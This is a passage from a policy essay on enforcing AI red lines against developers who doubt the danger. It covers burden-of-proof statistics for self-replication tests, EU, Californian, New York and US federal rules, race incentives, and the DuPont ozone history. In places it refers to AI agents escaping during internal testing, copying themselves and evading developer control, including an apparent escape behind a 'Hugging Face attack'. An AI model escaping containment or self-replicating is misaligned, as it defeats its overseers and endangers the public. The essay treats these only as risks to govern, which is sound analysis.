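Even if an outside evaluator counts three successes in 30 runs, that does not show that the system is over the 5% limit. A system with a true success rate of exactly 5% would still produce three or more copies in about 19% of such tests, and the result is consistent with any true rate from about 3% to 24%. Whoever has the burden of proof therefore loses, whether the government must prove that the rate exceeds 5% or the developer must prove that it is below 5%.

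A skeptical developer would therefore want the government to carry the burden of proof. By the usual statistical standard, the government would need to see a system copy itself in at least five of 30 runs to show that it exceeded the limit. A system that copied itself 10% of the time, twice the limit, would do so in only about 18% of such tests. The skeptic could also oppose longer tests because of their cost.

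Putting the burden of proof on the developer causes the opposite mistake. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 runs with no copies. A system with a true rate of 1%, well within the limit, would fail that test about 45% of the time. An overcautious official could then keep demanding more rounds, each with a new kind of attack.

Russell puts the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with operators of nuclear plants. An operator has to show that the expected time before damage to the core exceeds a set minimum. An inspector can then question the assumptions in the calculation, such as whether two tubes from the same manufacturer would fail independently. A critic replies that a regulator would lose track of such a proof after a dozen pages. Russell accepts that developers cannot show that today's language models comply with such rules, but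 he does not regard this as an excuse. Requiring strict proof would therefore amount to a ban for now, while a statistical test would let some systems through.

A rule also needs to say whether the developer may release its system before a dispute is settled. If it may, it has a reason to prolong the dispute, and once it publishes the weights, a later ruling against it will achieve nothing. But if the developer has to wait, an official with a weak case can still do it great damage. A 90-day hold on a product that earns $5 million a day would cost $450 million, even if the developer eventually won.

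Deadlines protect developers from slow officials, but they can also defeat the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposed US framework that would require a government center to evaluate each model before release but wouldn't let the center block it. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A skeptical developer could therefore avoid evaluation if the center were understaffed. For some dangers, a better compromise would allow limited access during a dispute but forbid publishing the weights. This would not work for a system that might escape during internal testing.

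### Who decides under current rules

Existing laws rely heavily on developers' own judgment. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that these rules repeatedly require companies to keep and publish a safety framework and to assess their models' risks. The rules differ more in what happens when a government disagrees with the company.

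Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that used more than 10^25 calculations in training counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission that it is an exception. The trigger is measurable and the burden of proof is on the developer, though the amount of computation is a crude measure of danger. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks. Under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them, and fine their developers.

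California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A skeptical developer can comply by setting high thresholds and keeping to them. Experts at the London meeting similarly recommended that regulators measure whether companies keep their existing commitments. That is easier than agreeing on common limits, but it would also let a skeptical developer comply by promising little.

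*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that kills more than 100 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Companies would choose the safeguards, but the attorney general could sue them. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Anthropic, which supported several state laws of this kind, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough.

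| Rule | Who decides whether a system crosses the line | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, then the Commission | Restrict or withdraw the model, or fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, using its own thresholds | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | The developer, then a court | Sue for $10–30 million |
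| US voluntary framework | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Examine the model if the developer agrees |
| US export-control order, June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Cut off foreign nationals' access |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge | Block the release |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | The government, after mandatory tests | Block release, internal use or training |

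The penalties matter as much as the judge. In the first section's example, a skeptic expected to gain $500 million from crossing a line, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Under the California or New York rules, a single violation would cost it no more than $30 million, even if punishment were certain. The largest European fine for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the skeptic if the chance of being fined were more than one in three. An order to withdraw the model, by contrast, takes away the profit itself.

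The US voluntary framework has less force. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, has the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. It does not mention biological weapons or replication. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, but a developer who doubts the danger can decline, because the order creates no power to block a release and says it authorizes no mandatory licensing. By October the government had not published the framework, and Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

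Ten days after the executive order, the government showed that it could bind a developer anyway. In a letter, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) called the department's order a de facto ban.

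The order worked regardless of what Anthropic believed about the danger, as a rule for skeptics must. But it used export law to address a safety question, and developers had no published threshold to test their models against beforehand. Cody also argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, sees the episode as further evidence that the United States needs a more stable system of regulation.

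The government's next step was again voluntary. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It includes internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. While the accord remains voluntary, a signatory that doubts the danger can ignore an auditor's warning.

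### Amodei's plan

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would take the final decision away from developers. He argued that one careless company could put the public at risk even if most others were careful. Under the proposal, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models for dangers including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.

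The government could block a release, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". Unlike a release-only rule, this would cover internal tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help a developer facing an overcautious official, but someone would still have to define "unacceptable" and decide who has to prove it.

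A draft bill that Anthropic had offered to lawmakers in October is narrower and more exact. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report within 72 hours of finding that a model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The department would then have to convince a federal judge before it could suspend the model, and no other agency could do so.

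An evaluator can't measure $1 billion in damage before it happens and has to predict it, so the trigger depends on what the evaluator believes about the risk. An overcautious evaluator could report almost any capable model if "could cause" means that the damage is merely possible, while a skeptic could argue that hardly any model qualifies if it means that the damage is likely. Requiring the department to persuade a judge puts the burden of proof on the government, which protects developers from a repeat of the June order but would leave many borderline systems on the market.

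Another part of Amodei's plan depends less on anyone's beliefs about danger. It would limit how fast AI can improve itself, perhaps by making companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days. An inspector can check a date more easily than a forecast, and a company would have to wait even if it thought the danger was imaginary. The company could still argue that its new model was not "significantly" more capable. An overcautious regulator could also make the wait so long that it became a pause, which Amodei opposes.

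Congress had not passed any of these proposals by early December. In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto new AI regulation.

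### Regulators have beliefs too

An outside judge can be as mistaken as a developer. People may blame an official for approving a dangerous model but rarely notice a useful one that never appeared, which gives officials a reason to be overcautious. Officials may also know too little. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have produced pointless paperwork. Officials can also be skeptics themselves. A regulator who shared President Trump's view that an AI takeover is a hoax would probably block few models.

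The developer is still not a better judge than an official, who doesn't usually profit from a release. A law can also let a developer appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision, and exact triggers leave less room for an official's beliefs, though they miss some dangers. But these protections work mainly against officials who block too much. If nobody in government believes in the danger, the developer will have nothing to appeal, so an appeal won't correct the mistake. A fixed requirement, such as a waiting period or a test the agency must run, would offer some protection against a skeptical government, as would letting outside groups challenge an approval.

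Critics also object that words such as "unreasonable" are too vague to enforce. Salib replies that this objection would apply to any law. A flexible standard can be useful while nobody knows which precautions work best, since it lets companies choose the least costly ones. This is a good argument for flexibility about precautions, but it is weaker when developers disagree about whether a danger exists at all, because a skeptic who sincerely believes the risk is tiny will also think that few precautions are reasonable.

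### Checking whether developers comply

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary of energy for science, argues that no rule can control AI development worldwide. Inspectors can look for nuclear programs because enrichment plants are large and uranium is hard to obtain. But a data center that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds. Regulators have power over banks because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad, spread out its operations or publish its model.

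Koonin adds that countries tend to keep agreements only while they lose little by doing so. AI could bring military power as well as better medicine and faster economic growth, so he expects unusually strong pressure to abandon any limits. Authoritarian countries could also cheat in secret while their democratic rivals complied openly.

These objections are strong against a worldwide ban that relies on finding every secret project, but weaker against a rule for the handful of companies that build the most capable models in the United States. Everyone knows who those companies are, and evaluators working inside them wouldn't have to rely on satellite monitoring. Koonin himself would require American developers to document their tests and incidents for a government body, which could demand safeguards before a problem became public. He opposes requiring approval before release, but the government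 body would need some power to stop a developer that thinks the requested safeguards are unnecessary.

That power would still end at the border, so it would not bind a more optimistic developer abroad. Koonin sees some hope for narrow international agreements, including one against using AI to design biological or chemical weapons, because the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are limited. He compares this to screening orders for synthetic DNA, where inspectors have something physical to check. With autonomous replication, they would have nothing physical to check, except perhaps the computers that the AI's copies would need.

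### When a weak rule makes things worse

A rule that is too weak can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer moves first, and the two share the revenue. If a rule sets a minimum safety level only for the finished product, the developer may do less to make its system safe, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference.

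In a simplified example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 units.

| Rule | Safety from general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
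| General developer must reach 0.5 and finished product 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The minimum of 0.4 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40 because the general developer earns slightly more if it stops contributing. Laufer and colleagues find that this cannot happen when the rule applies only to the general developer. A red line on replication or weapons uplift would mostly apply to that developer, so their result is a warning against shifting responsibility to the businesses that use its models. A weak rule could also fail in ways their result doesn't cover. For example, a developer might test less because it expects a government evaluator to catch any problems.

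The stricter rule in the last row doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. Neither company doubts the value of safety in this example. Without the rule, each adds less safety because it pays the full cost of what it adds but receives only half of the revenue.

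## Is binding skeptics the main thing red lines do?

Neither company in the last example was a skeptic, yet the strict rule helped both. Red lines can therefore be useful even if every developer believes in the danger. They might stop developers from racing each other despite a danger they all recognize, make them wait until they can control what they build, or restrain governments and users who never train a model. If red lines mostly do these other things, binding skeptics is a minor benefit.

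### When rivals will cross anyway

The decision rule in the first section treated each developer as if it were alone. Suppose instead that rivals will cross the line anyway with probability r, and that the same catastrophe follows whoever crosses. Holding back then makes a difference only if the rivals hold back too, which has a probability of 1 − r. A developer now crosses when

B > p × L × (1 − r) + q × F

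As before, crossing the red line is worth $1 billion to the developer, a catastrophe would cost it $100 billion, and a 30% chance of a $3 billion fine makes the expected penalty $0.9 billion.

| Developer | p × L × (1 − r) | Crosses with no penalty? | Expected cost with the penalty | Crosses with the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed (p = 5%), rivals hold back (r = 0) | $5bn | No | $5.9bn | No |
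| Alarmed (p = 5%), rivals probably cross (r = 90%) | $0.5bn | Yes | $1.4bn | No |
| Skeptical (p = 0.5%), rivals hold back (r = 0) | $0.5bn | Yes | $1.4bn | No |
| Skeptical (p = 0.5%), rivals probably cross (r = 90%) | $0.05bn | Yes | $0.95bn | Yes |

An alarmed developer that expects its rivals to cross a red line behaves exactly like a skeptic that doesn't expect them to. Both cross when there is no penalty, and the same penalty stops both, so an observer can't tell from conduct alone whether the belief gap or the incentive gap led a developer to cross. The two gaps also add up, because a skeptic that expects its rivals to cross will cross despite that penalty.

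An offer of mutual restraint would reveal more. If a credible agreement cut r from 90% to 20%, holding back would save the alarmed developer $4 billion, enough to make it stop without a fine. The skeptic would save only $0.4 billion and would still cross the red line. A developer that turns down a verified limit on everyone is more likely to be a skeptic than one that refuses to stop alone, although it might also distrust the verification. Nobody has yet made AI companies such an offer, so the support that four of their leaders expressed in September for slower development remains untested.

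The excuse that rivals will cross anyway depends on the catastrophe being the same whoever causes it. If each developer's system could fail in its own way, crossing would raise the chance of catastrophe by p × (1 − r × p). With p at 5% and r at 90%, that is about 4.8 percentage points, or $4.8 billion, and the alarmed developer should hold back. The excuse is much weaker for a company testing an agent that might escape than for one publishing weights like those a rival has already released, because a rival's escaped agent doesn't make the company's own any safer.

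### A race with known odds

An experiment published in July 2026 shows how people take risks when they can see the odds. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company that got further won 100 units of the game's currency.

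Unsafe development carried a private risk. The winner, or both companies if they tied, could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. A company that always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one that chose it in half the rounds faced half that. Participants could see how much risk they and their rival had built up.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found almost no difference, and unsafe choices were common even at 90%. Participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, took somewhat more risk. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

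The payoffs help to explain why. If a race lasts nine rounds and each company sticks to one choice throughout, a company can expect to earn these amounts:

| Maximum risk | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

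When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a company does better by matching its rival. At 60%, two safe companies earn 59 each and two unsafe ones earn 27 each. A rule that made two unsafe companies play safe would more than double their earnings, even though neither has misjudged the odds. At 10%, two unsafe companies earn slightly more than two safe ones, so the same rule would slightly reduce their earnings.

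The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if their rival had just done so. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, has weaker support. That pattern was barely statistically significant in one of the two most detailed analyses and not significant in the other. In a simpler analysis, companies that were ahead took slightly more risk, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and they say the results don't establish cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

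The experiment shows that people can take large risks without disagreeing about the odds, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the risk-taking in AI comes from competition. A setback in the game hurt only the company that suffered it, and losing the race was safe, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt the loser as much as the winner. Participants who behaved the same way at 60% and 90% may also have paid little attention to the numbers, which would be a kind of belief gap even though they had been told the odds.

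### Accidents, governments and users

In a failure of control, the developer by definition feared the danger and tried to avoid it, but how hard it tried depends partly on how serious it believed the danger was. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of escaping during a test, an escape counts as crossing the line, and $60 million of extra containment would cut the chance to 4%. The alarmed developer in the table (with r at zero) values the improvement at 6% of $5 billion, or $300 million, and pays for it. The skeptic values it at 6% of $0.5 billion, or $30 million, and doesn't. The expected penalty raises the skeptic's figure to $84 million, enough to justify the spending.

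Fines cannot remove the last 4%. If that is still too high, a red line has to forbid the test itself, because a ban on release would not prevent escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Red lines on use often restrain people who have not misjudged the risk. Better evidence that a model could help cause an epidemic makes the plan more attractive to a terrorist who wants one. A government that scores its citizens' behavior probably understands what it is doing and wants the result. Police and courts can punish a terrorist but may not be able to prevent the attack, so a red line against weapons uplift has to work mainly by restraining the developers whose models could help. It then matters again whether those developers believe their models are dangerous.

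Armies are more like companies racing each other. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Each government might fear that keeping people involved would slow its forces down, and a shared limit would reduce that worry without requiring either to change its view of the risk. The limit is still vague. Bessent first applied it to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations, and he did not explain how either country would check on the other.

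| Why someone crosses | Would proof of the danger stop them? | Would assurance about rivals stop them? | What a red line has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief gap | Usually | No | A cost that doesn't depend on belief |
| Incentive gap | No | Usually | Restraint on rivals at the same time |
| Failure of control | No, but it may lead to more care | No, but it may allow more time | A ban on building or testing before control exists |
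| A government or user wants the result | No | Sometimes, in an arms race | Limits on the use, or on whoever supplies the AI |

Among the leading American companies, the incentive gap probably explains more than the belief gap, because the leaders of most of them say the danger is serious and keep building anyway. But their fear of losing the race may depend on whether they think their rivals are skeptics. An alarmed developer in the example crosses only if it thinks r is above 80%. Suppose it has four rivals and thinks each has a 35% chance of being a skeptic that will cross whatever happens. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.65^4, or about 82%, so the alarmed developer crosses too. All five developers could be alarmed and still cross, because each suspects that some of the others doubt the danger.

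A rule that reliably stopped skeptics would remove this reason for racing. In a group of four alarmed developers and one skeptic, a penalty that only the skeptic needed could restrain all five, provided the others trusted it to work. Binding skeptics may therefore do more good than one would expect from their number. But it wouldn't remove reasons for racing that have nothing to do with skeptics, such as the profits of being first.

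### Would skeptics agree to be bound?

A treaty binds only the governments that join it. A government that already fears AI gives up little by joining, but one that doubts the danger sees no benefit in accepting the restrictions. The governments that most need binding are therefore the least likely to consent. This is the strongest objection to red lines as a way of binding skeptics, and it matters in practice because several of the most important developers are American and President Trump has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

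Trump's position has shifted, but not consistently. On September 24, two days after rejecting global control of AI at the United Nations, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" But Roytburg reports that Trump's officials had just held their first dialogue on AI with China, at which Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. By the end of that week, both governments had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Bessent said he also expected them to share methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

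On November 19 Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted "minimum guardrails". They had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and on the same day Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Nothing the two governments have announced would stop a company from building or releasing a model. An alert channel could still affect the belief gap, since each government would learn about incidents that might change its mind.

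It's hard to tell from Trump's conduct whether his beliefs changed or only his diplomacy, just as it's hard to infer a company's beliefs from its conduct. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he objected to joint governance on competitive grounds, which a president could do while taking the danger seriously. A government can also doubt one danger and fear another. The same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so it might accept a red line on hacking long before one on self-replication.

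If a skeptical developer's own government won't enforce a line, the expected penalty at home, q × F, is zero. Other governments can still raise the expected penalty by controlling access to their markets. In the example, a skeptic whose rivals hold back gains $0.5 billion from crossing, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. If other countries had a 30% chance of catching the skeptic and would then shut it out of markets worth $2 billion in profit, its expected loss would be $0.6 billion. That exceeds the gain, so the skeptic would hold back. The European Union already has the power to restrict models' access to its market.

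Banning a developer from foreign markets does little if it sells mostly at home or gives its weights away. The countries that impose the ban also lose a useful product, and the developer's government may retaliate. American limits on chip sales to China have a different purpose, but they show how the target can adapt. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because they were trying to make their own, although he thought they were many years behind.

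Willing countries can also form a coalition and hope that others join. The 21 governments that called for mandatory testing in September could start without the United States. But in July China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If the two groups set different red lines, developers could move to the more lenient group, and a skeptic's government could present any Western red line as a trade barrier.

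The remaining option is to start with red lines that skeptics think would demand little of them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty in September. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to get rival powers to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Amodei argued that even with that last limit, a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

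A red line can be easy to accept because it forbids nothing anyone wants to do, in which case it will change very little. A skeptic can also accept one easily because they are sure that the forbidden capability is decades away. That agreement is much more useful, since it hardly restricts the skeptic until they turn out to be wrong, and then it binds them. For example, a government that considers unauthorized self-replication science fiction could easily agree to ban it. Governments would have to agree on the ban soon, while such skeptics still expect that it will never restrict them.

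### Would reckless developers be too incompetent to matter?

Cutting corners often helps a company compete, according to *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement responds to the objection that developers who ignore danger may also be too incompetent to build anything dangerous, in which case it might not matter if they refuse to be bound. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down the flaw behind the fatal 737 MAX crashes, yet both companies are still giants of their industries. The supplement adds that in July 2025 xAI won a US defense contract while its chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler.

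These examples are all companies that survived. Others did not, such as Theranos, which collapsed after selling blood tests that didn't work. The examples show that a reckless company can be competent, not that most are. But one such company may be enough, because the most optimistic developer can set the level of risk for everyone.

Another problem with the claim is that skeptical developers are not necessarily careless. A skeptical developer may have excellent engineers and take great care over every danger it believes in. Even a less able developer may only be slower, reaching the same capability a year later, for example. That delay helps only if somebody uses it to build defenses or pass a law.

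Voluntary precautions can even help a skeptical developer catch up. Suppose two developers are equally able, but one spends 15% of its time on safety work that the other skips. After two years the cautious developer will be about three and a half months behind, or more if better models speed up research. But precautions can also cover their own cost by winning customers' trust, and Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, makes some of the most capable models. Competition therefore doesn't reliably eliminate either cautious or skeptical developers.

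The supplement argues that no team using anything like today's methods could build superintelligence without causing a catastrophe, and that even the more cautious companies are reckless. If that is right, a competent developer is no safer than an incompetent one, and would reach superintelligence sooner.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a test of whether a rule can bind a company that doubts the danger. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and the American chemical company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont called this an unproven theory, and in 1975 it pledged in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health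 by depleting ozone.

The pledge resembled an if-then commitment, except that it set no threshold and left DuPont to judge the evidence. For more than a decade the company judged that the science did not justify stopping. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. Around 1980 DuPont cut back its research on substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and had no market without regulation.

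In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont said it would support international limits on CFCs, while still opposing deep cuts. Officials in the Reagan administration argued over whether to seek a treaty at all, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The United States backed strong limits anyway, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production by the end of the 1990s.

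DuPont still doubted that cuts this deep were necessary. When three senators asked it to honor its pledge, its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on March 4, 1988, that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions. On March 15, the Ozone Trends Panel, an independent group of more than 100 scientists organized by NASA, reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere and that CFCs had largely caused the Antarctic hole. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

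Historians disagree about why DuPont accepted limits on CFCs. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gave scientific assessments an important role and doubted that DuPont had a head start in substitutes when it first accepted limits. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, emphasized regulation in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). American producers feared that Congress would restrict them alone, and preferred a treaty that also covered their foreign competitors. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont saw a chance to replace a cheap commodity with more profitable substitutes, which customers would buy only if governments restricted CFCs.

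The timing suggests that the evidence caused DuPont's final decision, because substitutes can't have become much more profitable in the 20 days after Heckert's letter. But the Senate approved the treaty on March 14, the day before the panel reported, and the panel's findings made stricter rules likely. DuPont could have changed its view of the ozone layer, of what governments would do, or both. Fear that it alone would be restricted explains its support for limits in 1986 better than belief in the danger does, since it was still disputing the need for deep cuts two years later.

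The treaty did cover DuPont while the company was still skeptical. Even if the panel had never reported, DuPont would have had to cut its production once the rules took effect, whatever Heckert believed. The pledge had produced no phase-out in nearly 13 years.

The protocol also gave reluctant governments reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed outside, so those countries lost export markets. In 1990 members set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for phasing out CFCs, and China and India joined soon afterward. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

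AI developers would be harder to persuade than DuPont was. Scientists could measure ozone loss from the ground and from satellites, and the damage built up slowly enough for governments to act after they had seen it. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas advanced models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.
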